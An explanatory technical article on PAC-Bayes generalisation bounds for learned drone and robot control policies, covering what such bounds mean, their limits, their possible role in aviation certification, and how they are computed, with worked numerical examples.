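# Bounds on the cost of learned drone policies in unseen environments and their use in certification

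## What does a bound on a drone policy's cost say?

A generalisation bound for a drone is an upper limit on how badly its control software will do, on average, in places where the drone has never flown. Engineers compute the limit from a finite set of example places and attach a confidence to it, such as 99%. The method comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how well a program trained on some examples, such as labelled photographs, will handle others. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) extended it to robots with complicated dynamics and rich sensor input, to their knowledge for the first time. The bound is needed because of overfitting, in which software tuned on a fixed set of examples picks up the peculiarities of that set and so can score better there than anywhere else.

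### One drone, many obstacle fields

Suppose a 75-gram drone has to fly through a netted hall for five seconds, past upright cylinders, and then land. It receives the distance to the nearest object along each of 40 rays, and ten times a second a rule turns those 40 numbers into a steering command. This rule is the drone's policy, written π. Here the policy is a weighted sum that steers the drone away from nearby objects, and the weights are its parameters, which are set by learning. In other drones the policy is a neural network that reads camera images, and the definitions below apply to those policies too.

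The environment, E, is everything outside the drone that affects the flight. In the hall, E is the position and radius of every cylinder. Majumdar and colleagues also include gusts of wind, but other authors keep wind separate, so what a bound covers depends on which convention it uses. A rollout is one run of the policy in one environment. In the simplest version of the theory, the environment includes everything random, even the starting position, so the same policy flies the same path every time it runs in the same environment.

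Each rollout gets a cost between 0 and 1. For the drone in the hall, the cost is 1 if it hits something or fails to land safely, and 0 otherwise. Costs can also be graded. In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021) scored a simulated drone by the share of its 14 manoeuvres that it failed to complete before a collision. An average cost of 0.2 on that scale could mean that one flight in five crashes on the first manoeuvre and the rest finish, or that every flight crashes about four fifths of the way through. One minus the average cost is therefore a success rate only when the cost is all-or-nothing, although Gurgen and colleagues paraphrase their result as a share of environments successfully crossed.

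Layouts come from somewhere. In a simulator, a short program picks the number of cylinders and scatters them at random; outdoors, the layouts come from however trees grow and people build. Either way there is an environment distribution, D, which gives the probability of each layout. Outdoors nobody can write D down, and the theory doesn't ask anyone to. It asks for a sample of environments that come from D independently, each one on its own and without influence from the ones before it. (A thousand snapshots along one forest path are nearer to a single sample than to a thousand.)

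The quantity of interest is the expected cost, the average of the cost over everything D can produce:

$$C_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim D}\,[\,C(\pi; E)\,]$$

With an all-or-nothing cost, $C_D(\pi)$ is the fraction of environments in which the policy fails, weighted by how often they occur. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require flying in every possible environment. A bound is a number, computed from the sample, that $C_D(\pi)$ should not exceed.

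### Two probabilities in one sentence

Majumdar and colleagues trained such a drone on 1,000 simulated layouts and showed, with 99% confidence, that its expected success rate in new environments is at least 88.6%. Equivalently, its expected cost is at most 0.114. The 99% and the 88.6% are probabilities of different events.

The 88.6% concerns future environments. If D goes on producing layouts, the drone will get through at least that share of them in the long run. "New" here means new draws from the same D, which in this case is a simulator's random generator. (Strictly, the figure belongs to a probability distribution over policies, from which the operator draws one, so the average runs over that draw too.)

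The 99% concerns the sample. Imagine that many laboratories repeat the whole exercise, each with its own 1,000 layouts. Every laboratory gets a different sample, ends up with a somewhat different policy, and prints a different number where this one printed 88.6%. In the long run at least 99 laboratories in 100 print a number that really is a floor on their policy's success rate. The others had an unluckily easy sample, and their true rate is lower than the one they printed. In symbols, with S for the sample of N environments and δ for the permitted rate of invalid bounds, here 0.01:

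$$\Pr_{S \sim D^N}\big[\,C_D(\pi_S) \le \text{bound}(S)\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Computer scientists call guarantees like this "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) explain that "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ, and "approximately" to the risk that remains even when the bound is valid. Their own guarantee is slightly different because it is meant for environments where the same policy can do well on one run and badly on the next. For the drone, it might be that, with 99% confidence, the policy succeeds in at least 95% of runs on at least 90% of new layouts. This directly limits the share of bad layouts, which an average over all layouts and runs does not.

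Some statistical methods combine the two probabilities into one figure that averages over both the sample and the new case. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) examines a drawback of this approach, that the success rate for a particular training set can be well below the stated figure. A developer has only one training set and one policy to fly, so a bound that keeps the probabilities separate is more useful.

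The 99% describes how reliable the procedure is, not the probability that this particular floor of 88.6% is true. The policy has a fixed, unknown success rate under D, which either reaches 88.6% or doesn't, so nothing random remains once the floor has been computed. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this misreading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, and quote Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, rejecting it outright. It is also number 19 in the list of misreadings in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, which adds that giving a probability for one computed interval requires a prior distribution, meaning further assumptions about which values were plausible to begin with. PAC-Bayes bounds also use something called a prior, but Majumdar and colleagues note that theirs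 need not be true in any Bayesian sense, and using it does not make the 99% a probability that the floor is true.

This matters in practice. If a developer computes twenty bounds from twenty samples and reports the best one, the 99% confidence level no longer applies, because it was calculated for a procedure that doesn't include choosing among bounds.

### Why neither number is the chance that the next flight is safe

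Suppose D produces two kinds of layout, with invented collision rates:

| Layout | Share of D | Collision rate | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% | 2% | 0.018 |
| Dense | 10% | 80% | 0.080 |
| All | 100% | | 0.098 |

The expected success rate is 90.2%, so a floor of 88.6% is valid. An operator facing a dense layout has a 20% chance of a safe flight, and one facing an open layout has a 98% chance. For an operator who knows only that the next layout will come from D, the chance is 90.2%, but the bound guarantees only that it is at least 88.6%. The 99% does not enter this calculation because it applies to the drawing of the sample, which happened before anyone brought a drone to the field.

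The bound can hold even if the policy fails often on a minority of layouts. If the overall failure rate is at most 11.4%, the policy can fail at most 57% of the time on a group that makes up a fifth of all layouts (0.114 divided by 0.2). It can fail every time on a group that makes up less than 11.4% of them.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the same gap in medicine. A doctor's predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of the patients under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Earlier results that they review show that, without assumptions about the distribution, any method that guarantees 95% for each patient must give ranges of infinite expected length. Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, for every subgroup above a certain size, and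 proved that this is hardly better than the crude remedy of demanding a much higher overall rate. Their theorems concern prediction ranges and don't apply directly to collision rates, but the practical lesson is probably the same, that a developer who wants a bound for dense layouts should specify those layouts in advance and sample enough of them.

### Averages, worst cases and measured rates

Engineers can also use a control barrier function, which gives a worst-case guarantee and involves no averaging. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, describes it as a mathematical construction that takes a model of the robot's dynamics and a set of safe states. If the proof succeeds, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there on every trajectory the modelled dynamics can produce. This guarantee requires no sample of environments and isn't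 qualified by a 99% confidence level.

Wan and colleagues stress that formal guarantees hold only where the state estimates and assumed dynamics represent the real task, and that a neural network used in place of the exact barrier function has the guarantee only after a separate verification step. For a drone flying among unknown obstacles, a worst-case bound over all layouts is useless because some possible layouts have no way through. A developer can at least hope to bound the average cost over D.

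The two kinds of guarantee can also be combined in one flight. Gurgen and colleagues treat obstacle layouts on average and wind in the worst case. Their drone flies a sequence of motion primitives, short manoeuvres that engineers prepare in advance. Around each one they compute a funnel, a region that the drone cannot leave as long as the disturbance stays under a stated limit. They calculate the cost from the whole funnel, so if any part of it touches a cylinder, the manoeuvre counts as a collision, even if the real drone would have missed. The real cost therefore cannot exceed the funnel's cost while the wind stays within the limit, and an ordinary generalisation bound on the funnel's cost also covers these windy flights. There is no guarantee for gusts beyond the limit.

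A measured success rate describes only the trials that were run. When Majumdar and colleagues flew the real drone past obstacles it had not met before, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, or 90%, but another 20 might have given 16 or 20 successes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats evaluation as estimating a policy's mean performance over the environment distribution from a list of outcomes, with a confidence interval around the estimate. With so few flights, that interval is wide. By the standard binomial calculation, 18 successes in 20 independent trials support a lower bound of only about 64% at 99% confidence. The guaranteed 88.6% is close to the measured 90%, but it is a lower bound on the mean success rate over the environment distribution rather than a summary of 20 flights.

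A weak bound may reflect a weak policy or just a small sample of training environments. The gap between a bound and the actual value is easiest to see in simulation, where researchers can run a policy enough times to estimate the actual value accurately. Majumdar and colleagues trained a simulated ground vehicle on 100 layouts and could guarantee an expected success rate of at least 82.2%, while tests on a further 100,000 layouts put the actual rate at about 91.3%. With 10,000 training layouts, the guarantee rose to 90.4%, but the actual rate barely changed.

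### Three meanings of "certify"

All of these papers use the vocabulary of certificates. Gurgen and colleagues call their bound a certificate of the planner's performance, and Schnitzer and colleagues say theirs can be interpreted as a safety certificate. In this mathematical sense, a certificate is a proven inequality together with its assumptions, and anyone with the data and the proof can issue one. The usage becomes ambiguous when it borrows regulatory terms. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating policies that a vendor supplies as a black box, says that a lower confidence limit on average performance "formally certifies" the policy within its operational design domain (the written conditions in which a system is meant to work), although no authority is involved.

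In aviation, certification is an authority's finding that a design meets its safety requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues type certificates for aircraft designs, and a drone manufacturer can apply for one even where the rules don't require it. Permission to carry out a particular operation is separate. Under EASA's rules, an operator in the medium-risk "specific" category needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority, unless it declares that it will follow a standard scenario or holds a certificate that lets it approve its own flights.

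## Why would a certifier want such a bound before the drone flies?

Suppose an aviation authority has to decide whether a drone with a learned policy may carry parcels across a region. Nobody can list all the obstacle layouts and winds that the drone will meet, and a learned policy can do well on its training examples but fail elsewhere. Some failures would injure people or destroy the aircraft, so the operator should not discover them in service. The authority must therefore base its approval on a claim about environments that nobody has tried yet, such as a generalisation bound from the manufacturer.

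None of these premises holds for every drone, and a bound is not the only way to support a claim about unseen environments.

### Can anyone list the environments?

For some operations, a manufacturer can test a drone in nearly every environment it will encounter. A drone that photographs the same warehouse shelves every night, for example, encounters only one layout. Outdoors, the number of possible environments quickly becomes too large to test. Ten identical obstacles on a grid of 100 positions can be arranged in about 17 trillion ways. Hongkai Dai, a roboticist at the Toyota Research Institute, points out in Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory* that the training set for an autonomous drone or car "cannot cover every possible scenario".

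Wind makes the list of cases to test longer still, because its effect depends on where the obstacles are, and a list of layouts alone would miss it. In *WAND*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) flew two policies in simulation through one fixed layout in a steady crosswind of 7.5 m/s, with 20 flights per policy in each of two opposite wind directions. Both policies estimated the push of the wind and corrected for it, but only one also used the estimate to choose its path. That policy succeeded in every flight, and passed the central cluster of obstacles on a different side when the wind reversed. The other succeeded in 60% of flights with the wind in one direction and in none with the wind reversed.

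An engineer can still prove things about infinitely many environments without listing them if the environments share some property, such as wide gaps between obstacles. The premise therefore rules out exhaustive testing but not other kinds of proof.

### Do learned policies fail away from their training examples?

A high score in a familiar setting can mislead, and an experiment in *Flying on Imagination* (Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis, 2026) isolates the effect fairly well. The researchers trained four policies for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in the same simulated room with five upright panels, changing only where the panels stood. One policy always saw the same arrangement, and it completed 99.5% of 200 test flights there. When the panels stood at random positions, it completed 75.0% and crashed in the rest. A policy trained on random positions completed 88.0% in the same test,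 so the policy with the best score in its own training arrangement was the worse choice for a new room.

In a room with ten panels, the policy trained on one arrangement fell to 54.5%. Overfitting explains only part of that drop, because ten panels are harder to avoid than five, and even the best of the four policies reached only 72.0% there.

Zanatta and colleagues then flew all four policies on a real drone. In a corridor resembling the simulated room, each policy succeeded in all three flights. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial objects, the policy trained on one arrangement failed all three flights, while the others succeeded in all of theirs.

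Policies trained on varied examples often transfer well. In *ClearNav*, Azad, Huang and Li (2026) trained a camera-guided policy to slow down near obstacles and look where it is going. In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) taught a 50-gram drone to fly through gates in the wind from a fan. In *Learning step-level dynamic soaring in shear flow*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated glider to draw energy from the wind as an albatross does, by repeatedly crossing between slow air near the sea and faster air above it.

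| Study | Training (simulated unless stated) | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azad and colleagues | Static clutter | 18 new simulated settings with static obstacles, 2,304 flights | 97.1% success |
| Azad and colleagues | Static clutter | 11 simulated settings with moving obstacles, 264 flights | 73.9% success |
| Tang and colleagues | Static clutter; wind uniform across the scene; wind estimator then tuned on about 10 minutes of real flight | Two real indoor scenes with fans, up to about 7.2 m/s | 18 of 20 flights |
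| Habel and colleagues | One gate, one fan | Four real gates, one of them moving, and a fan following the drone | 9 of 10 flights finished, with 5 gate hits |
| Chen and colleagues | Wind varying with height only | Simulated wind that also varies from place to place | Above 95% success |

These good results show that learned policies can perform well in new conditions, but each percentage depends heavily on the tests the researchers chose. The 97.1% is a plain average over 18 settings, where success ranged from 89.1%, with tightly clustered obstacles, to 100%. An operator whose sites resemble the tight cluster should expect a rate closer to 89.1%.

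Real flights show the same spread. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), one unchanged policy reached its goal in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights in three arenas. Both crashes in the densest arena happened in cluttered pockets. Speed also affected the policy in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026), which succeeded in around 94% of flights or more at most combinations of speed and obstacle density, but noticeably less often above 8 m/s among 300 obstacles.

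Success may also depend on parts of the drone that nobody trained. Habel and colleagues used the same learning set-up with two conventional controllers, which turn the policy's desired velocity into motor commands. With a controller that reacts to measured accelerations, the drone coped with six gates and four fans. With the drone's standard controller, it finished none of its ten flights in that scenario. A bound on the policy alone would mean little here, so the rollouts behind it need to include the controller that will actually fly. (The study's headline figure of 94.6% is not a success rate either. It averages the shares of flights finished, gates passed and gates left untouched.)

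The soaring glider is the most impressive case of transfer in wind, partly because its failures have a physical explanation. Success fell when the wind pattern changed over distances shorter than about 87 metres. Chen and colleagues relate this to the length of a half-turn, π times the turning radius R:

$$\pi R \approx \frac{2\pi m}{\rho\, S\, C_L \sin\phi}$$

Here m is the glider's mass, ρ the air density, S the wing area, C_L the lift coefficient and φ the bank angle. Speed cancels out because the available lift and the force needed to turn both grow with its square, so the glider cannot turn more tightly by slowing down. It also cannot follow a wind that changes within a half-turn.

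A certifier could use that limit, but the success rate above 95% is not yet a guarantee. The researchers measured it in wind fields they generated from one mathematical pattern, and they did not aim to estimate how often each kind of wind occurs over a real sea. If the wind at some site varied over less than 87 metres on one day in five, the average success there could be far below 95%. The simulator also treats the glider as a point mass, and no aircraft has flown the policy. A generalisation bound would supply a confidence level and tie the success rate to a stated distribution of winds, but it would not correct errors in how the simulator represents the glider.

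A policy can do well in one test and still fail under a different change in conditions. Another policy in the same study received its observations in coordinates fixed to the Earth rather than to the glider. It succeeded in 88.0% of ordinary tests but in 0% when the wind blew from a direction not used in training.

The definition of success also matters. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) tested a policy trained in simulated winds of 3 to 12 m/s. In all 90 tests at 13 to 15 m/s, the policy followed its path better than a conventional controller. Its typical error was 1.30 metres, compared with 5.19 metres for the conventional controller, but its error was 3.8 metres in its worst test. Such an error may be harmless in open air but would cause a crash between trees two metres apart.

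### Must the failures come to light before service?

The case for having a bound before flight grows stronger with the weight of the aircraft and the number of people underneath it. A 50-gram drone in a netted hall doesn't need one, because a crash only breaks a propeller and test flights may be the quickest way to learn about failures. Majumdar and colleagues accept trials on real hardware as a source of cost data for tasks such as grasping objects, because a dropped mug endangers nobody.

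How useful the bound is to a certifier also depends on the kind of failure. Nearly all the failed flights in the simulations by Zanatta and colleagues were crashes, whereas the soaring glider mostly failed by running out of time on long journeys while still airborne. A cost that scores both as 1 doesn't distinguish a crash from a late arrival. If the authority is concerned about injury, the bound should be on a cost that counts injuries, or at least crashes.

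An operator could sensibly limit the harm by starting over empty fields and moving towards the town as experience accumulates. But flights over fields are evidence only of how the drone behaves there, so somebody would still have to approve the first flight between buildings without a record from that environment.

Even if every test flight succeeds, a manufacturer may not have shown that its drone is reliable enough to certify. The drone in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) completed 20 real flights, totalling 589 metres, without a collision. In simulation, the same approach succeeded only 86% of the time and had trouble backtracking in maze-like places such as a mine. These results are compatible because the real flights and the simulations covered different places. Even if the 20 flights had taken place in environments drawn independently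 from one distribution, they would show only that the success rate is at least about 79%, with 99% confidence.

Flying more often in the same place does not show how a policy will perform in a new one. The policy that Zanatta and colleagues trained on one arrangement passed every flight in the familiar corridor, but a hundred more flights there would not have shown how it would perform in the L-shaped one. Testing can be enough if the manufacturer draws enough test sites, each independently, from the environments of the intended operation. The number of failures then gives a held-out bound, which is a generalisation bound for a finished policy. The objection that testing is enough therefore holds only for tests that produce such a bound.

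Finding a failure in a real test flight also means that the drone has actually failed. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that traditional methods would need an infeasible amount of testing to establish safety, partly because a learned system's behaviour comes mainly from its training data rather than its code. They propose searching for failures in simulation first, using a fast, crude simulator to choose which cases to run in a slow, accurate one. This search can show that a policy fails, and how. But if it finds no failures, the authority still has no failure rate, because the search deliberately picks unusual environments instead of sampling environments in proportion to how often they occur.

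### What do the other methods assume?

A planner can avoid statistics by always keeping an escape route available. The drone moves forward only if it could still stop, or circle, in space it already knows to be free. Majumdar and colleagues object that this can make the drone extremely conservative. For example, a drone flying at 5 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² needs about 4.2 metres to stop. If a tailwind accelerates it forward at 2 m/s², only 1 m/s² of braking is left and the stopping distance grows to 12.5 metres. In dense woodland the drone will rarely see that much free space, so it must fly slowly. The method also assumes that a stationary drone is safe, which is untrue in a wind too strong for it to hold its position.

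Other planners come with a proof that they will get through if obstacles are far enough apart. Where an operator can check the spacing, as in an orchard, the proof may be a better basis for approval than a bound because it covers every layout that meets the condition. Majumdar and colleagues reply that real environments rarely meet such conditions. They also note that the conditions are specific to navigation, and it is unclear what would replace them for a task like grasping.

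Robust control requires an explicit description of the uncertainty, such as a maximum gust or a range of possible masses, and yields a controller that works for everything within that description. Engineers can often describe the uncertainty in the drone itself by fitting a model to flight data. Describing the surroundings is much harder, since nobody knows how to specify the set of all forests. Tang and colleagues add that robust planners need enough control authority (spare thrust) to counter the wind, and that strong, fast-changing wind can leave errors that reduce the clearance around obstacles. This is a reason to use robust control for the disturbances that engineers can describe, as the funnel method of Gurgen and colleagues does with wind, and to use a generalisation bound for the obstacles.

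Another approach models the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which unseen obstacles are a hidden part of the system's state. The planner assigns probabilities to what may lie around the corner and updates them as sensor readings arrive. This takes heavy computation and requires someone to specify the distribution of environments, which Majumdar and colleagues regard as extremely challenging for real places. A generalisation bound needs only a sample from that distribution.

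That advantage is smaller than it looks when the sample comes from a simulator, because whoever writes the random generator, as Majumdar's group did for its drone, has specified a distribution. The advantage is real when the sample consists of scans of actual forests or streets, but someone must still be able to compute the policy's cost in each scanned place, and the resulting bound may be too weak. Majumdar told Princeton University that his group's guarantees ranged from about 80% to 95% success, and that for a drone in a real environment 95% "probably isn't good enough".

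### Does a safety filter make the bound unnecessary?

A safety filter is a conventional program that checks each command from the learned policy and overrides the dangerous ones. The objection is that if the filter is sound, it doesn't matter how unreliable the learned policy is.

This is right for some hazards. The boundary of a permitted flying area is known in advance, and a filter with a trustworthy position signal and enough thrust can keep the drone inside it whatever the policy commands. Unknown obstacles are harder, because the filter can only act on what the sensors detect. Baheri and colleagues describe a filter that predicts where the drone could be over the next few seconds and switches to a backup controller if any of those positions is unsafe. Their safety guarantee assumes that the filter detects each violation before it happens and that the backup controller provably avoids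 it. The prediction also needs a stated limit on the wind, and their method leaves out other aircraft that nobody can control or predict. The filter therefore needs the same sort of assumptions as robust control.

Flight results give some idea of the risk that remains with a shield. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers rearranged a 15-metre obstacle course before each real flight. The drone succeeded every time in the two easier settings, but at 7 m/s its success rate was 90% and 80% in the two hardest. In simulation, its success rate was 64% among dense moving obstacles, which it had not met in training. These figures do not separate the shield's contribution from the policy's, but they show that even with a shield, the drone failed at a rate an authority would want to know.

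A developer can use both the bound and the filter. If the rollouts used to compute the bound run with the filter on, the bound applies to the policy and filter together. The cost should count unfinished flights as well as collisions, possibly in a separate bound, because a filter that stopped the drone whenever safety was uncertain would prevent most collisions but allow very few deliveries.

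## How is a bound computed from training environments?

Majumdar and colleagues took the mathematics of their method, PAC-Bayes control, from supervised learning, in which a program learns to label inputs such as photographs from correctly labelled examples. They showed that the mathematics also works when each example is a complete flight instead of a labelled photograph.

| Supervised learning | Policy learning |
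|---|---|
| An input, such as a photograph | An environment |
| A program that turns the input into a label | A rollout, in which the policy and the drone's dynamics turn the environment into a flight path |
| A loss for a wrong label | The cost of the flight |

The proofs do not depend on how the program gets from input to label. The drone's dynamics and sensors can therefore be arbitrarily complicated, as long as someone can compute the cost of a flight in every training environment, normally by simulation.

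Each environment counts as one example, however long the flight lasts. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the basic PAC-Bayes inequality assumes bounded losses and independent data, and that typical reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error, violates both assumptions. PAC-Bayes control avoids this difficulty because its costs lie between 0 and 1 and it requires independence only between environments. Successive moments of a flight can therefore be strongly dependent, as they usually are, without invalidating the bound.

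### The inequality

Before looking at any training environment, the developer fixes a probability distribution over policies, the prior P₀. It might give equal weight to each of 100 hand-designed policies. The developer then samples N environments independently from D, computes what the policies cost there, and chooses a second distribution, the posterior P, which favours the policies that did well. (Despite its name, the posterior need not follow Bayes' rule.) With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

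$$C_D(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{\delta}}{2N}}$$

The left side is the expected cost in new environments, averaged over policies drawn from P. The training cost $C_S(P)$ is the same average over the N training environments. The square root term allows for the possibility that the training environments were unusually easy for the chosen policies.

The first term in the allowance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a finite set of policies it is

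$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi)\,\ln\frac{P(\pi)}{P_0(\pi)}$$

The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is zero if the two are equal. If the posterior puts all its weight on one policy π, the divergence is ln(1/P₀(π)), where P₀(π) is the policy's prior probability, so a policy with a lower prior probability adds more to the bound.

The second term, ln(2√N/δ), grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% adds only 2.3 to the numerator. The denominator grows with the number of environments, N, so the allowance shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

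The inequality holds for every posterior at once, so a developer can search through as many posteriors as computing time allows and report the one with the lowest bound, still with 99% confidence. But a developer who tries several priors on the same sample and reports the best result has to divide δ among the priors to keep that confidence.

### Why the prior has to come first

The proof shows where the requirement comes from. It uses the KL divergence between two failure rates,

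$$\mathrm{kl}(p\|q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is large when an observed rate p would be surprising if the true rate were q.

1. Take one policy, chosen before the sample. Its training cost will usually be close to its expected cost, so the quantity exp(N · kl(C_S(π)‖C_D(π))) is usually small. Its average over all possible samples is at most 2√N, if N is at least 8.
2. The same limit applies to the average over policies drawn from the prior, provided that the prior is the same for every sample. A positive quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the average stays below 2√N/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
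3. A standard inequality converts averages under the prior into averages under the posterior, and the conversion adds KL(P‖P₀).

Putting these together gives

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(C_S(P)\,\|\,C_D(P)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{N}}{\delta}}{N}$$

The second step fails if the developer chooses the prior after seeing the sample. As an extreme, invented case, suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, each of which crashes in a random half of all layouts. In a sample of 1,000 layouts, about one of these policies will have a perfect record by luck. If the developer then put the whole prior on that policy, the divergence would be zero and the formula would limit the policy's cost to 0.009, although its true cost is 0.5. With a prior fixed in advance that gives every policy equal weight, the divergence is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, and the limit is 0.504, which is above the true cost.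 Even a neural network with only 32 weights of 32 bits each has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, although most of them would not behave independently.

A poor prior makes the bound weaker but not invalid.

### Inverting the divergence

The inequality at the end of the proof limits the expected cost only indirectly. To get a numerical bound, the developer finds the largest q for which kl(C_S(P)‖q) is at most the right-hand side. This q is the KL inverse, and a computer finds it in a fraction of a second.

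The simpler square-root formula follows from the same inequality, but it is looser because it replaces kl(p‖q) with the smaller quantity 2(p − q)². The difference is small when failure rates are near 50%. It is much larger at the low failure rates that matter for certification, because the simpler formula does not account for the fact that a rate near 7% varies less from sample to sample than a rate near 50%.

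Gurgen and colleagues use a third version. With R for the fraction under the square root in the first formula, it reads

$$C_D(P) \le \Big(\sqrt{C_S(P) + R} + \sqrt{R}\Big)^2$$

This also tightens as the training cost falls, and it is easier to minimise than the KL inverse.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a developer has 100 policies with equal prior weight, samples 1,000 layouts, and wants 99% confidence. One policy collides in 7% of the layouts, and the developer puts all the posterior weight on it.

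| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln 100 | 4.61 |
| Confidence term | ln(2√1000 / 0.01) | 8.75 |
| Simple formula | 0.07 + √(13.36 / 2000) | 0.152 |
| Gurgen's version | (√(0.07 + 0.00668) + √0.00668)² | 0.129 |
| KL inverse | largest q with kl(0.07‖q) ≤ 0.01336 | 0.119 |

All three bounds are valid for the same data, and the developer would report 0.119, which gives a guaranteed success rate of 88.1%. The simple formula would have given 84.8%.

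Choosing among 100 policies raises the bound only slightly. If the developer had chosen this policy before sampling, the divergence would be zero and the KL inverse would give 0.109. With a million policies in the set and the same training cost, it would give 0.137. If ten of the 100 policies had all scored 7%, spreading the weight evenly over them would reduce the divergence to ln 10 and the bound to 0.114. A group of good policies can therefore get a lower bound than a single policy that is only slightly better.

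### Training on a finite set of policies

Majumdar and colleagues choose the posterior that makes the bound as small as possible, instead of training a policy in the usual way and computing a bound afterwards. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that roboticists increasingly use PAC-Bayes bounds both as certificates and as training objectives.

If the set of policies is finite, the developer runs every policy in every training environment and records the costs in a table. The training cost of any posterior is then a weighted average of the policies' average costs, which requires no further simulation. To choose the weights, Majumdar and colleagues fix a size for the allowance, find the posterior with the lowest training cost within that limit, and repeat this for a range of sizes. Each of these problems is convex, so a solver cannot get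 stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. They use the simple formula in the search and the KL inverse to compute the bound they report.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this on the simulated ground vehicle mentioned earlier, which drove at 2.5 m/s for five seconds in a walled square, 10 metres on a side, with 20 to 40 cylinders. The vehicle measured distances along 20 rays and steered by a weighted sum of the inverse distances. Two numbers determined the weights, and trying 5 values of one with 10 of the other gave 50 policies. A collision had a cost of 1. They gave all 50 policies equal prior weight, set the confidence level at 99%, and estimated the true cost on 100,000 further layouts.

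| Training layouts | Bound on expected cost | True cost (estimate) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 | 0.013 |

A hundred layouts were apparently enough to find good weights among the 50 candidates, and the other 9,900 tightened the bound without making the robot perform better. Adding more layouts could not bring a valid bound below the true cost of about 0.083. An operator who needed a collision rate of 1% would need better policies to start from or better sensors.

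The first row also shows that the KL inverse tightens the bound. With 100 layouts, the allowance in the simple formula is at least 0.195 even if the divergence is zero, which is more than the whole reported bound of 0.178.

Each simulated run took about 0.01 seconds, so running 50 policies in 100 layouts took less than a minute. Each convex problem took about 0.05 seconds to solve. A drone simulator that renders camera images would be slower, but the runs are independent and can be spread over many machines.

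### Training a neural network

A neural network has continuous weights, so nobody can list its possible policies in a table. Majumdar and colleagues use a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for each weight, with a mean and a variance that training adjusts. The KL divergence then has an exact formula. If the variances stay at their prior values, each weight adds

$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2 s_0}$$

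where μ is the trained mean, μ₀ the prior mean and s₀ the prior variance. Moving one weight by a full prior standard deviation adds 0.5. That is negligible for ten weights, but it can ruin the bound for a large network. If training moved each of 100,000 weights by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence would be 500. With 2,000 environments, 99% confidence and a training cost of 0.07, the KL inverse would give about 0.38.

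Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the means and variances in the direction that lowers the bound. At each step, it estimates that direction using one set of weights drawn from the current distribution.

This procedure cannot use an all-or-nothing collision cost to improve the policy, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change whether a crash occurs. Majumdar and colleagues therefore train on a surrogate cost that changes smoothly. For the ground robot, the surrogate falls as the smallest distance to an obstacle along the path increases. They use the surrogate only to find the posterior, and compute the reported bound with the original collision cost. A badly chosen surrogate can therefore produce a poor policy or a weak bound, but it cannot make the bound invalid.

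There is one more source of error. With continuous weights, nobody can compute the average training cost over the posterior exactly. The developer draws L policies from the finished posterior, runs each of them in all N environments, and averages. A second bound, with its own permitted failure rate δ′, covers the error in that average:

$$C_S(P) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\hat{C}_S(P)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{L}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta'}\right)$$

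The result replaces the training cost in the main bound, and the total confidence is 1 − δ − δ′. Majumdar and colleagues used δ = 0.009 and δ′ = 0.001, for a total confidence of 99%. The correction is smaller when L, the number of draws, is larger. It raises a measured average of 0.07 to 0.076 with 30,000 draws, but to 0.106 with 1,000. Schnitzer and colleagues make a similar correction for a single fixed policy, because they estimate its performance in each environment from a limited number of runs.

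Random gusts or sensor noise within a flight can be included in the same way, as extra random quantities in each draw. They add nothing to the KL divergence because their distribution is the same before and after training. The developer must be able to simulate them, and they must be independent of the policy's parameters.

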